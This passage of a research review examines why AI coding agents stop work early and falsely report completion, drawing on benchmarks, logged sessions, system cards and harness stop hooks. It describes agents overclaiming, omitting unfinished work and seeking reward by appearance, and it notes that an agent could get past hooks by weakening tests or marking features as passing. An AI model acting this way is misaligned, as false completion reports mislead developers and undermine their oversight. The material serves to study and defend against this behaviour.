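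Early stopping could also become more common simply because it happens to go along with high scores. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this process with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait's average changes from one generation to the next. For a trait that is visible in the model's output, it reads

Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*)

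Here *s* is 1 if a run shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and *T* is the share of runs that show it. A training update multiplies each run's probability by a factor *ω*. If *ω* is higher on average for runs with the trait, the covariance between *s* and *ω* is positive and the trait becomes more common, whatever the reason those runs scored well.

Suppose that 10% of an agent's runs stop after one light check. These early-stopping runs pass the grader 60% of the time, while longer runs pass 50% of the time, perhaps because some run out of budget. Each update makes passing runs 1.25 times as likely relative to failing ones. On average, this multiplies the weight of early-stopping runs by 0.6 × 1.25 + 0.4 = 1.15 and the weight of longer runs by 0.5 × 1.25 + 0.5 = 1.125. The first update raises the share of early-stopping runs from 10% to 10.2%. But each update multiplies their odds by 1.15/1.125,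 or about 1.022, so after 100 updates the odds are about nine times higher and half of all runs stop early. This calculation assumes fixed pass rates, which would change in real training. If the grader caught unfinished work and early-stopping runs passed less often than longer ones, the updates would make early stopping rarer.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation by training a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that each came with a hint about the answer. The reward depended only on whether the model answered correctly. After 100 updates, models trained on hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. The equation closely tracked this change during training. Following a hint is much simpler than deciding when to end a coding run, but the result shows that rewarding correct answers can teach a model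 a shortcut that leads to wrong ones.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, predicts that more varied training with the same amount of compute favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, illustrates why. Working out what a grader wants can help on all kinds of tasks and improves with practice on any of them, while a trick for one kind of task gets practice only on that kind.

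This conclusion depends on the toy model's assumptions that reasoning about the grader helps on average and carries over to new tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. The model's author calls several of its simplifications unrealistic. A commenter raised the more specific doubt that motives tied to a particular task might make the best strategies for it easier to find. For early stopping, the frameworks mainly suggest measuring whether runs that stop early score better during training than longer runs at the same task.

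### Requirements that fail silently

The second possible cause is the feedback an agent gets while it works. If code calls a function that doesn't exist, the agent gets an error it can fix, but it gets no error if the code ignores the user's fifth requirement.

In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) observed this difference in business software. They set up a fictional company in Odoo, a program for managing orders, stock and staff in a business. They then gave 20 scenarios of increasing difficulty to agents running on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one, an agent had to supply two customers with chairs by different deadlines, stay within their budgets and keep a profit margin of at least 25%. The agents wrote and ran their own scripts. Afterwards, a separate program compared the company's database with the required result.

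Claude scored above 80% on the easy scenarios, but both models broke down as the constraints multiplied. Their mistakes often produced code that ran perfectly well:

- A policy allowed purchases only from American suppliers. The database recorded each supplier's country, but the agent's code looked for words such as "American" and "Northern" in the suppliers' names.
- An employee's days off had to be consecutive. The agent ignored the rule and split them up.
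- The agent had to remove circuit boards damaged by condensation. It assumed that they were in a fridge, searched for a fridge that did not exist, found no boards and concluded that someone had already thrown them away.

Odoo rejected badly formed commands but didn't flag these violations. The agent almost always reported success, whether its solution was right or wrong. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that training on code teaches models to treat running without errors as completing the task, because code gives clear feedback during training. If so, silent failures come partly from the rewards discussed above.

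They did not test this explanation. The agents may instead have found the harder scenarios too difficult and reported success because of the overconfidence described in the previous section. A direct test would run the same scenarios twice, once as they are and once with Odoo returning an error whenever an order breaks a policy. If agents kept working and fixed those orders in the second version, the missing feedback would be a cause of early stopping. If they still broke the rules after several error messages, lack of ability would be the more likely cause.

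Error messages alone would probably not be enough to make agents finish the work. The terminal agents that Luo and colleagues studied repaired only about half of the errors their first checks detected. When agents in FeatureArc stopped with tests still failing, they usually dismissed those tests.

### Stopping as the context window fills

Some models appear to rush to finish as they near the limit of their context window. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up tasks too early when it sensed that it was near the limit, a behaviour sometimes called "context anxiety". Anthropic's engineers added context resets to the harness in response. When they used the same harness with a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, the behaviour was gone and the resets were no longer needed.

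Anthropic's post gives no rates of early stopping for either model. The comparison suggests that the problem came from the model, because the harness stayed the same. But the two models differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show what removed the behaviour. The resets, which were meant to prevent early stopping, could also have hidden any that remained in Opus 4.5. Running both models with and without resets would show whether they did.

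Another useful experiment would keep the task and conversation the same but vary how much context the model is told it has left. If the model stopped earlier when told that little remained, its estimate of the remaining context would be a cause. The experiment would also distinguish context anxiety from the loss of old instructions when a harness summarises a long conversation. An agent that has lost instructions stops early because a requirement is no longer in its context, so telling it that it has more room wouldn't help.

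### Keeping agents at work

The simplest explanation for unfinished work is that the agent can't solve the rest of the task, so continuing wouldn't help. Researchers can test this by preventing agents from stopping and checking whether the results improve.

*PaperBench* (2025) tested models that are now old. Agents had 12 hours to reproduce the results of machine-learning papers, writing all the code themselves, and a detailed rubric gave credit for partial success. The basic harness included a tool for submitting the work, and most models used it to finish early. Their usual justification was that the instructions required only a partial reproduction, when they actually required a full one.

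The researchers then built a second harness, IterativeAgent. Unlike the first, it prompted the model each time to take only the next step, had no submit tool, and sent another message instead of ending the run when a reply contained no tool call. They ran three of the models in both harnesses.

| Model | Score when free to submit | Score in IterativeAgent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% | −4.9 points |
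| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% | +11.2 points |
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% | +5.9 points |

The two OpenAI models gained a lot, so their earlier failure was not entirely due to a lack of ability. Claude did worse. It was the only model that did not often finish early in the basic harness, so it had less to gain from being made to keep working, and the step-by-step prompts may have suited it less well. The experiment can't show how much each of the three changes contributed, because they were made together. *PaperBench* reports that the prompts alone made early finishing much less likely, which suggests that an agent's stopping point depends partly on how the harness phrases its requests.

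More time made much less difference than changing the harness. When o1 had 36 hours in IterativeAgent instead of 12, its score rose only from 24.4% to 26.0%, so by then the limit was probably its ability to make progress rather than time.

Extra work may help current agents even less after they have passed their own checks. In the SWE-bench runs that Yang and colleagues replayed, extra work did not reliably fix what those checks had missed. Some deployed tools now send agents back to work automatically, but unless something in the extra rounds reveals what is missing, an agent may spend them rechecking code it has already accepted.

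## What agents report when work is incomplete

When a coding agent stops, the user normally reads its final message, not the hundreds of commands before it. In the expense-tracking example, the agent reported that CSV and JSON export were in place, although JSON export was still a placeholder. Until then, the premature acceptance had affected only the run, but now the developer might release the feature believing it was finished. If the agent had reported the placeholder, the code would still have been unfinished, but the developer would not have been misled.

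### Four kinds of final message

An agent that leaves work unfinished can admit it, not mention it, claim to have done the work, or be mistaken about whether it is finished. The first three examples below come from *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026), and the fourth is the AdaLoRA run from DeployBench, described earlier.

| Kind of message | What the agent reported | What its record shows |
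|---|---|---|
| Honest partial report | Claude Opus 5 had to vet 240 mathematical proofs. It said that it had read 74 line by line, and named 113 unread proofs as the main gap. | It had opened all 74. |
| Silent omission | GPT-5.6 Terra, reviewing a payments service, said that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". | This was true, but it never opened 85 of them. |
| Overclaim | Claude Sonnet 5 said that it had read all 240 proofs in full. | It had opened one. |
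| Sincere but wrong claim | GPT-5.3-Codex reported success after a test on a toy model. | The test had passed, but the experiment the user needed could not run. |

"Sincere" here means only that the agent's record doesn't contradict the claim, since nobody can observe directly what the model believed.

Overclaiming and false success are different faults. An agent that says it ran the tests when it didn't has overclaimed, even if the code is correct. The AdaLoRA run was a false success without an overclaim, because the agent had run the test it relied on. A reviewer can detect an overclaim by comparing the agent's message with the record of the run, but has to examine the software to detect a false success.

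One message can mix true statements, overclaims and mistakes. In the expense-tracking example, "all tests pass" was true. The claim that JSON export was in place was an overclaim, because it contradicted the agent's own comment in the code. The message also implied that the whole feature was finished, although deleted expenses still appeared in the export. This was probably just a mistake, because the agent's plan never included the requirement to leave them out.

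### Comparing reports with the record

Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench to measure how often agents misreport the extent of their work. It has five jobs in which an agent reviews a set of files and writes a one-page brief: auditing the security of a billing service (100 files), reviewing an infrastructure configuration (100), deciding whether to release a payments service (221), vetting mathematical proofs (240) and planning a software team's next two weeks or so of work from its backlog (519). The researchers planted one to four defects in each set. In the prompts, they asked the agents to explain how they had scoped their reviews and did not pressure them to hide anything.

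Eight proprietary models ran in their developers' own command-line products, and four open models ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three jobs involving code. This gave 1,140 runs.

A program measured coverage from the record of each run. It counted a file as opened if a command's output included at least one line that appeared in no other file in the set. A search result could meet this standard, but a directory listing could not. Reading by subagents, which are additional model instances that an agent starts to do part of a job, also counted. The standard is generous, and 17.8% of the runs that opened every file still read less than half of the lines.

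If a run left any file unopened, Claude Opus 4.8 compared the agent's final message and saved brief with the list of those files and classified the run as an admission, an omission or an explicit overclaim. Smyth and colleagues call the last two "misleading".

| Model | Runs | Opened every file | Admission | Omission | Explicit overclaim | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
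| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100 | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100 | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96.2% |
| Grok-4.6 | 100 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85.0% |
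| GLM-5.3 | 100 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 100 | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100 | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100 | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82.5% |
| All twelve | 1,140 | 366 | 152 | 213 | 409 | 80.4% |

Across the study's twelve models, agents left at least one file unopened in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%), and 622 of those 774 reports (80.4%) were misleading. That share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Misleading reports made up 54.6% of all runs.

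An agent's claim to have read everything was therefore poor evidence that it had. At most 366 of the 775 such claims (47%) were right, because only 366 runs opened every file.

When a review was incomplete, Grok-4.6 usually left that out but rarely made an outright false claim, while Claude Opus 5 either admitted the gap or explicitly denied it. A test that counted only false statements would rank Grok first, although three-quarters of its incomplete reviews were misleading.

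The explicit overclaims are the strongest part of this evidence. An agent can reasonably review a project with targeted searches, and readers may disagree about whether Terra's "enumerated and compiled" was misleading or just incomplete. When Smyth and colleagues had the judge classify every incomplete run eight times, it gave the same verdict all eight times for 91.1% of runs, and most of the disagreements were between omission and overclaim. This consistency doesn't rule out errors that the judge makes every time.

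Limited context window space doesn't explain why the proprietary models left files unopened. The largest job would have filled 76% of the smallest window among them, and the other four jobs would each have filled 27% or less.

### What the false claims concealed

In one security audit, Claude Fable 5 wrote that it had read the full source code. It had opened 41 of the 100 files and found none of the four planted defects, which included code that stored full payment-card numbers. Three of the defects were in files it never opened.

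Across all the runs, agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 720 of 1,237 planted defects (58.2%), about 1.8 times the miss rate of agents that had opened every file (342 of 1,055, or 32.4%). Agents that did not mention that their review was incomplete missed 42.0%.

Unread evidence accounts for much of the difference, and the claim didn't cause the misses. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time when they hadn't. The 1.8 ratio also pools different models and jobs of varying difficulty. Agents that honestly reported partial work missed the most defects (76.8%), partly because many of these reports came from the proof review, where defects were hard to spot, but readers of these reports knew that the review had gaps.

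OverclaimBench tests agents on reviewing files rather than writing code. The agents had no tests to pass, and their only product was a brief, which can't be run the way new code can. Smyth and colleagues designed the jobs to demand thorough reading because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce overclaims, and they refined the jobs mainly by testing Claude Opus. The rates are evidence that current agents misreport long, tedious work, but they don't predict how often an ordinary bug fix will end in a false report.

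### Requiring agents to delegate

An agent could divide a tedious review of hundreds of files among subagents. Smyth and colleagues tested this with the three Claude and three GPT-5.6 models. The prompt required the agents to delegate substantial parts of the review in 600 runs and to do all the work themselves in another 600.

| Measure | Delegation prohibited | Delegation required |
|---|---|---|
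| Average share of files opened | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Average share of lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 | 195 |
| Incomplete reviews with an explicit overclaim | 60.5% | 50.3% |
| Incomplete reviews with a misleading report | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Delegation improved the reviews and reduced misleading reports from 46% to 30.5% of all runs. But when a review remained incomplete, the user was less likely to hear about it. In the Claude models, the share of incomplete reviews with a misleading report rose significantly, while in the GPT models it was already above 90% and changed little.

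One possible reason is that the main agent sees only its subagents' reports. If a subagent skips six files and reports that its batch is done, the main agent may repeat the claim because it has no evidence that it is false. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. The reviews that stayed incomplete may also have had smaller gaps, which are easier to overlook.

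The instruction to work alone may have made Claude Opus 5 more thorough. Opus left 61 of 100 reviews incomplete under the ordinary prompts, where it never delegated, but only 28 when the prompt told it to do all of the work itself. The other five models changed less, and the experiment wasn't designed for this comparison.

### False reports in real sessions

OverclaimBench uses artificial jobs and checks agents' reports against a complete record. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 logged sessions from 1,639 repositories, in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The sessions took place between September 2024 and April 2026. Some developers had saved their chat histories in public repositories, and others had opted into public logging.

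The researchers searched for episodes of misalignment, which they defined as breakdowns that became visible when the developer corrected the agent or objected:

1. GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole and recorded possible episodes, with quotations as evidence.
2. In a second pass, GPT-5.4 checked whether the evidence supported each record. It kept 16,118 of 29,896.
3. GPT-5.4 then labelled the type and cause of each episode, with more than one label allowed.

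Two human reviewers examined 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% of them genuine. On a smaller sample, the type labels matched human labels 84% of the time.

Inaccurate self-reporting, such as claiming success, completion or readiness too early, appeared in 22.58% of the episodes, or about 3,640. These recorded episodes cover at most 18% of sessions, and less if some sessions had more than one. The true share of sessions with a false report could be higher, because the method misses any that the developer never noticed or silently fixed.

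In one episode, a developer asked the agent to recheck "task 211" item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that it had reviewed the documentation, the code and the results of running the code, and that all 10 tasks were in place. The developer then tried to add an extra IP address and got an error because the database had no `extra_ips` column.

The exchange doesn't show which of the four kinds of message this was. If the agent had run some checks that never touched that column, its claim was sincere but wrong. If it had run no checks, its mention of "executable verification" was an overclaim. Tang and colleagues labelled the cause undeterminable, as they did for about half of the causes assigned to inaccurate self-reports.

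Over time, the rate of misalignment per user message fell, while the share of misalignment episodes with inaccurate self-reporting rose. That share can rise even if false reports become less common, as long as other failures decline faster. Part of the rise may also reflect the growing number of command-line sessions in the later data, where 26.66% of episodes involved inaccurate self-reporting, compared with 20.36% in code editors. The upward trend wasn't statistically significant within either group.

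### What developers measure before release

AI companies publish system cards, which describe a new model's tests and risks, and some now cover false reports of completion. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, covers them in two ways.

The Mythos 5.1 card reports an audit of about 4,100 sessions, in which an investigator model places the tested model in simulated situations and a judge model scores its behaviour. The judge checks for "false completion claims", meaning claims that a task is complete, successful or verified when it isn't. Mythos 5.1 had a lower (better) score on this than earlier models. The card warns that such scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because they depend on the mix of situations. The judge also scored important omissions and failures to disclose lazy behaviour. Apart from a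 few named improvements, the card describes the results as broadly similar to those of recent models. A model can therefore make fewer false claims without becoming much more open about what it skipped.

Anthropic also screened training episodes for final reports that contradicted what the model had done, flagging only clear-cut cases. On a shared set of training tasks, it flagged 0.59% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. Claude Fable 5's rate was 0.20% across its full training mix, but it explicitly overclaimed in 39% of its OverclaimBench runs.

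These figures can both be right. The training screen covers many kinds of task, including ones the model presumably finished, and ignores doubtful cases, while OverclaimBench uses tasks that its designers knew would tempt agents to skip work. Results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 vary even more. The training screen flagged it in 0.46% of episodes, but on a code-summary test it wrote dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5, according to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of Anthropic's earlier card for Fable 5. A single percentage is weak evidence about a model's honesty unless the reader knows what the model was doing.

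OpenAI's published figures are less specific. According to Smyth and colleagues, the GPT-5.6 system card lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding traffic. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the most common behaviour in the card's chart at about 0.25% of coding tasks taken from OpenAI employees. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the newer GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. That count combines different behaviours, so false claims of completion may not have halved.

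### Greenblatt's argument about overselling

Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) that current models generally tend to oversell their work. The post draws mainly on work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on large, hard-to-check tasks that agents did unsupervised. In Greenblatt's experience, Opus 4.5 regularly failed to finish such tasks but claimed it had. Its reports listed everything it had done, sometimes with check marks, and left out or played down what it hadn't done. It tended to skip harder parts whose absence was less obvious.

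In one example, an agent was asked to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets a program do other work while it waits, and to make the program interruptible at several points. The agent had written a plan that included testing.

1. Opus 4.5 added asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program went on using the old ones. It added no interruptions and ran no tests.
2. The existing tests passed, because they still ran the old code.
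3. The final message called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions "for backward compatibility".
4. Greenblatt asked whether the agent had actually carried out the conversion, and it answered that it hadn't.
5. Told to remove the old versions, it did only part of the job and again didn't mention the rest.

Greenblatt calls the underlying tendency "apparent-success-seeking", meaning that the model pursues the appearance of success, sometimes at the expense of actual success. The suspected cause is training in which graders of hard-to-check tasks rewarded work that looked complete. This resembles the reward-seeking discussed in the previous section, but Greenblatt expects it to be a mix of habits that were rewarded in training rather than one coherent goal.

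The post describes detailed cases but gives no systematic counts, and Greenblatt says that this way of using agents makes such problems more common and more visible. Opus 4.6 left tasks badly incomplete less often, which Greenblatt attributes mostly to its larger context window. For tasks of comparable difficulty, Greenblatt gives about a 70% chance that these problems will be greatly reduced within a year and about a 45% chance that they will have virtually disappeared by then. Greenblatt expects similar behaviour to persist on tasks where even experts struggle to check the work.

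### Dishonesty, carelessness or poor tracking

Researchers disagree about why models give false reports. A model may have information that contradicts the report but leave it out because favorable reports are rewarded. It may describe what a finished job normally looks like without checking its own work. Or it may have lost track of what it did over a long run.

The best evidence against innocent error is that agents often give the right answer when asked. Greenblatt found that agents typically answered "did you complete the full instructions?" with an immediate no. They therefore had access to the information, but may not have consulted it until asked. Greenblatt reports no case in which an Anthropic model lied directly and obviously on purpose, and suspects "subconscious" drives and motivated reasoning more than deliberate deceit.

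In OverclaimBench, agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. Poor tracking alone doesn't explain this well. An agent that opened 237 of 240 files might lose count, but Claude Sonnet 5 had opened only one. If miscounting were the main cause, false claims should be concentrated among nearly complete reviews.

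Carelessness fits that pattern better, because an agent that never checks its record will write the same report whatever the record contains. Smyth and colleagues saw something similar when they gave a model a single faulty proof to approve. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step correctly without noting the change. It also wrote that every step had a justification, although the faulty one had none. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model may have been describing the proof it expected to see, though they do not treat this interpretation as established.

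They also suggest two ways training could produce overclaims. Graders may have rewarded convincing reports of work the model hadn't done. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did what they reported, and so never learned the difference between finishing a job and reporting it finished. Anthropic's screening found some false reports during training, which is evidence against the second explanation for Claude models. The first explanation requires that such reports earned high rewards, and the screening doesn't show whether they did.

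To help separate the explanations, the harness could ask the agent, just before its final report, to list the files it hadn't opened. If the list were wrong, the agent would have lost track of what it had opened. If the list were right and the report then became accurate, the agent had only needed a prompt to check. If the agent listed the files correctly and still claimed a complete review, the false claim would be much harder to excuse.

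## Stopping rules enforced outside the model

In the basic loop, a run ends when the model sends a message without a tool call. A developer can add a rule that makes the harness run a check first and send the model back to work if the check fails. In O'Connor's notation, whether *h*(*x*, *c*) = **1** then depends on the state of the project, *x*, as well as the form of the reply, *c*.

An external stopping rule helps only if it changes what the agent does. The terminal agents that Luo and colleagues studied checked 99.5% of their candidates without being told to, so requiring "some check" would have changed almost nothing. A rule can do more if it specifies which check runs, ensures the check covers the final version of the code, or prevents the agent from dismissing a failure.

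### A stop hook, step by step

Hooks are scripts that a harness runs at set points in a session. OpenAI's documentation lists a stop hook for Codex, and Anthropic's guide explains in detail how the one in Claude Code works. For the expense-tracking application, a developer could write this:

```bash
#!/bin/bash
# runs each time the agent tries to end its turn
if ! output=$( (make build && pytest) 2>&1 ); then
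    echo "$output" | tail -n 40 >&2    # goes back to the agent
    exit 2                             # block the stop
fi
exit 0                                 # allow the stop
```

1. The agent tries to end its turn.
2. Claude Code runs the script, which builds the application and runs all 124 tests.
3. If everything passes, the script exits with code 0 and the turn ends.
4. If the build or a test fails, the script exits with code 2. Claude Code passes the error output to the model, which continues working.
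5. The script runs again the next time the agent tries to stop.
6. If the hook blocks eight times in a row and the agent uses no tool in between, Claude Code overrides the hook and ends the turn with a warning.

Small mistakes in the script can disable the rule. Test programs usually signal a failure with exit code 1. By default, Claude Code treats that code as a fault in the hook, shows an error notice and lets the agent stop. A hook that only runs the test command may therefore never block the agent.

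The cap of eight, meant to prevent endless loops, doesn't apply to an agent that edits a file between attempts, so the developer still needs a limit on turns or spending. Anthropic also tells developers to make the hook exit early if the field `stop_hook_active` is true, which means the hook has already sent the agent back once. A hook that follows this advice lets the agent stop on its second attempt even if the tests still fail.

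In the expense-tracking example, the hook would have made no difference, because all 124 tests passed. Adding a line to search the code for "TODO" would have caught the JSON placeholder, although the agent could pass that check by deleting the comment. No such search would have found the forgotten rule about deleted expenses.

An agent can also get past the hook by weakening the tests. Another hook can block edits to the test files, but it must cover shell commands as well as the editing tools, because the agent can change files with either.

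### Goals judged by a second model

Some requirements are easier to describe than to write as a script. Claude Code's `/goal` command accepts a condition in ordinary language. After each turn, a small, fast model reads the condition and the conversation and classifies the goal as met, not yet met or impossible. If the goal is not yet met, the agent gets the reason and starts another turn. Otherwise the loop ends. Anthropic describes the command as a stop hook with a model in place of the script, so that a fresh model determines when the work is complete.

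This second model cannot run commands or open files, so it can check only what the coding agent has brought into the conversation. If the condition were "users can export their expenses as JSON", the conversation would contain a passing test called `test_json_export`. To reject the work, the model would have to detect the placeholder among the earlier edits.

Anthropic therefore recommends conditions that the agent's own output can demonstrate, with a measurable result, a stated way to prove it and any limits on how the agent may achieve it. For example, a condition might require that all the tests in one folder pass and that no other test file changes. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* explains that exact criteria free the agent from deciding what is "good enough". But the more exact the condition, the more it resembles a script, with the same blind spots. Even a turn limit written into the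 condition, such as "or stop after 20 turns", depends on the agent's progress reports and the second model's reading of them.

Claude Code also has an experimental hook that starts a subagent, which can use tools to inspect the project. By default, the subagent has 60 seconds and up to 50 turns. Anthropic recommends ordinary scripts for production work.

Codex also has a /goal command, but it lets the coding agent judge its own work. According to OpenAI's *Prompting*, the goal text is both the starting prompt and the criteria Codex uses to decide whether the task is complete. Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, observes that the feature consists mainly of prompts that the harness adds at the end of each turn. The loop ends when Codex judges the goal complete or the token budget runs out. These prompts may keep a requirement from being lost in a long conversation, but they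 don't remove the agent's leniency toward its own code.

An agent may also neglect part of a goal that has several parts. The security firm Trail of Bits used `/goal` to look for bugs in open-source software, including the compression library zlib. In *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026), the firm reports that when one goal included both finding bugs and reaching high test coverage, the agent did one far better than the other. It recommends giving each agent a single outcome. The firm bases this on experience and gives no counts, but many ordinary feature requests have several requirements, as the expense-tracking one does.

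### Restarting the agent with the same prompt

The "Ralph Wiggum" loop, which Geoffrey Huntley published in July 2025, doesn't let the agent decide when to stop, but it doesn't check anything either. The basic version, reproduced in HumanLayer's *A Brief History of Ralph*, is one line of shell code that repeatedly starts an agent with the same instructions until someone interrupts it. Each restart begins a new conversation, which should remove the extra leniency that Khullar and colleagues found in same-conversation reviews.

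Without a stopping rule, an agent in a loop can also run too long and add things nobody wanted. HumanLayer describes this as "overbaking" and gives post-quantum cryptography as an example.

Anthropic's *Ralph Loop* describes a plugin version in which a stop hook catches each attempt to finish and resends the original prompt, leaving the edited files in place. This version ends when the model writes an agreed phrase, such as "DONE", or reaches a maximum number of iterations. The harness checks for an exact match to the phrase, and the *Ralph Wiggum Plugin* documentation advises users to rely on the iteration limit as their main safeguard. An agent that wrongly judges its work complete can write the phrase and end the loop on its first attempt.

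| Mechanism | Who or what allows the run to end | Evidence behind the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Stop hook with a script | The script's exit code | Whatever the script runs |
| Goal in Claude Code | A second model | The conversation |
| Goal in Codex | The coding agent, or a token budget | Whatever the agent chooses to examine |
| Ralph plugin | A phrase from the coding agent, or an iteration limit | None required |

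Restarts help most when an agent stops while it could still make progress, as the two OpenAI models did in *PaperBench*. They help less once the agent's own checks pass.

### Anthropic's feature list

An agent has more chances to stop early when a project lasts many sessions. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* described two ways Claude failed to build a large web application, a copy of claude.ai. Claude often tried to build everything at once and ran out of context with a feature half written. Later in a project, Claude would sometimes start a new session, see working features and declare the job done.

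Anthropic's remedy was a written list of everything the application should do. An initializer, which is the first session with a special prompt, expands the user's short request into more than 200 features and marks them all as failing. It also writes a setup script and a progress log. Each later session works on one feature and may change only that feature's status. JR Academy, a training provider, calls this an "immutable end-to-end feature list". In the expense-tracking application, one entry might look like this:

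```json
{
  "description": "Deleted expenses do not appear in the export",
  "steps": ["Add two expenses", "Delete one of them",
            "Export as CSV", "Check that the file has only the other"],
  "passes": false
}
```

The list gives every new session a record of what remains.

| Omission | Does the list reveal it? |
|---|---|
| A later session mistakes partial progress for a finished project | Yes, because the missing features are still marked as failing |
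| The agent forgets a requirement while coding | Yes, if the initializer listed it |
| The initializer overlooks a requirement | No |
| A feature is a stub | Only if a session carries out the listed steps |
| New work breaks a feature already marked as passing | Only if a session tests it again |

The coding agent still decides whether a feature passes, because it changes the status itself. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, ericfode's summary of Anthropic's article, lists as a weakness that agents often marked features as complete without testing them end to end. A stop hook could prevent the run from ending while any feature is marked as failing, but the agent could get past it by marking those features as passing. Anthropic later moved the judging to a separate evaluator agent.

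The list also takes a long time to work through. According to a demonstration package on PyPI, a site for sharing Python software, each coding session can take 5 to 15 minutes. At one feature per session, 200 features would take about 17 to 50 hours. Anthropic's article describes its engineers' observations but does not measure how much the list reduced premature acceptance.

### Spotify's verifiers

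Spotify uses outside checks when agents make the same kind of change across thousands of software components. Each agent's output is a pull request (PR), a proposed change that engineers can review and merge. In December 2025, Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* ranked three kinds of failure. Failing to produce a PR is a minor annoyance, and producing one that fails the company's automatic tests is frustrating. The most serious failure is a PR that passes the tests but does the wrong thing, because reviewers can easily miss the mistake among thousands of PRs.

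The checks run in this order:

1. The harness looks at the project's files and selects suitable verifiers. For example, a file called `pom.xml` activates the verifier for Maven, a tool for building Java programs.
2. The agent can call the verifiers while it works, through a single tool that hides the details of each one. On failure, many of them return only the most relevant error messages, which saves context.
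3. When the agent tries to finish, all the relevant verifiers run again. In Claude Code, a stop hook starts them.
4. A language model then compares the agent's changes with the original prompt.
5. If a verifier fails at this stage, the system does not open a PR, and the user gets an error message.

Spotify's system handles failure more safely than a hook that lets the turn end after several blocks, because it keeps failing code out of the review queue. When Claude Code reaches its cap on blocks, the turn ends with a warning and the failing code stays in the project.

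The fourth step also compares the code with the request, which no command did in the expense-tracking run. Spotify added this step because some agents did more than they were asked, such as refactoring code or disabling flaky tests (tests that sometimes fail even when the code hasn't changed). Across thousands of sessions, the judge rejected about a quarter, and the agent corrected course in half of those. So in roughly one session in eight, the agent did not resolve the judge's objection.

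These figures measure how often the judge intervened, but not how often it was right. Spotify had not yet evaluated the judge, so the judge may have rejected good changes and approved incomplete ones. The most common reason for rejection was work outside the prompt, which is a different fault from stopping too early. Spotify reports that agents without these feedback loops often produced code that didn't work, but gives no rates for comparison.

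### Measuring the final version before accepting it

*Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026) separates the effect of a stopping rule from the effect of feedback in a controlled experiment. Four models designed mechanical parts, such as washers and brackets, by writing Python code. Software then measured each part exactly and compared it with the written specification. The 13 tasks had 122 checks in total, and each model attempted every task three times under each condition, for 156 attempts per condition.

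- In the single-shot condition, the model wrote the code once and never saw the result.
- In the tool-use condition, the harness ran each version of the code and returned measurements such as the part's volume and the position of its holes. If the model wrote "DONE" in the same reply as new code, the harness did not accept it. The model had to see measurements of that code first.
- In the multi-agent condition, the same model played a planner, a coder and a checker. The checker received the same kinds of measurement and decided whether to accept the part.

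The feedback never included the target values or a verdict, so the model still had to compare the measurements with the specification itself.

To isolate the effect of the stopping rule, Rodrigues and colleagues also ran the tool-use condition with an older rule, which ended the run when a reply contained both new code and "DONE". The feedback was the same under both rules. They counted a run as a silent failure if the agent claimed completion and the part was a valid solid but failed at least one check.

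| Condition | Correct parts | Completion claims that were right | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-shot | 64.1% | 64.1% | 22 of 156 |
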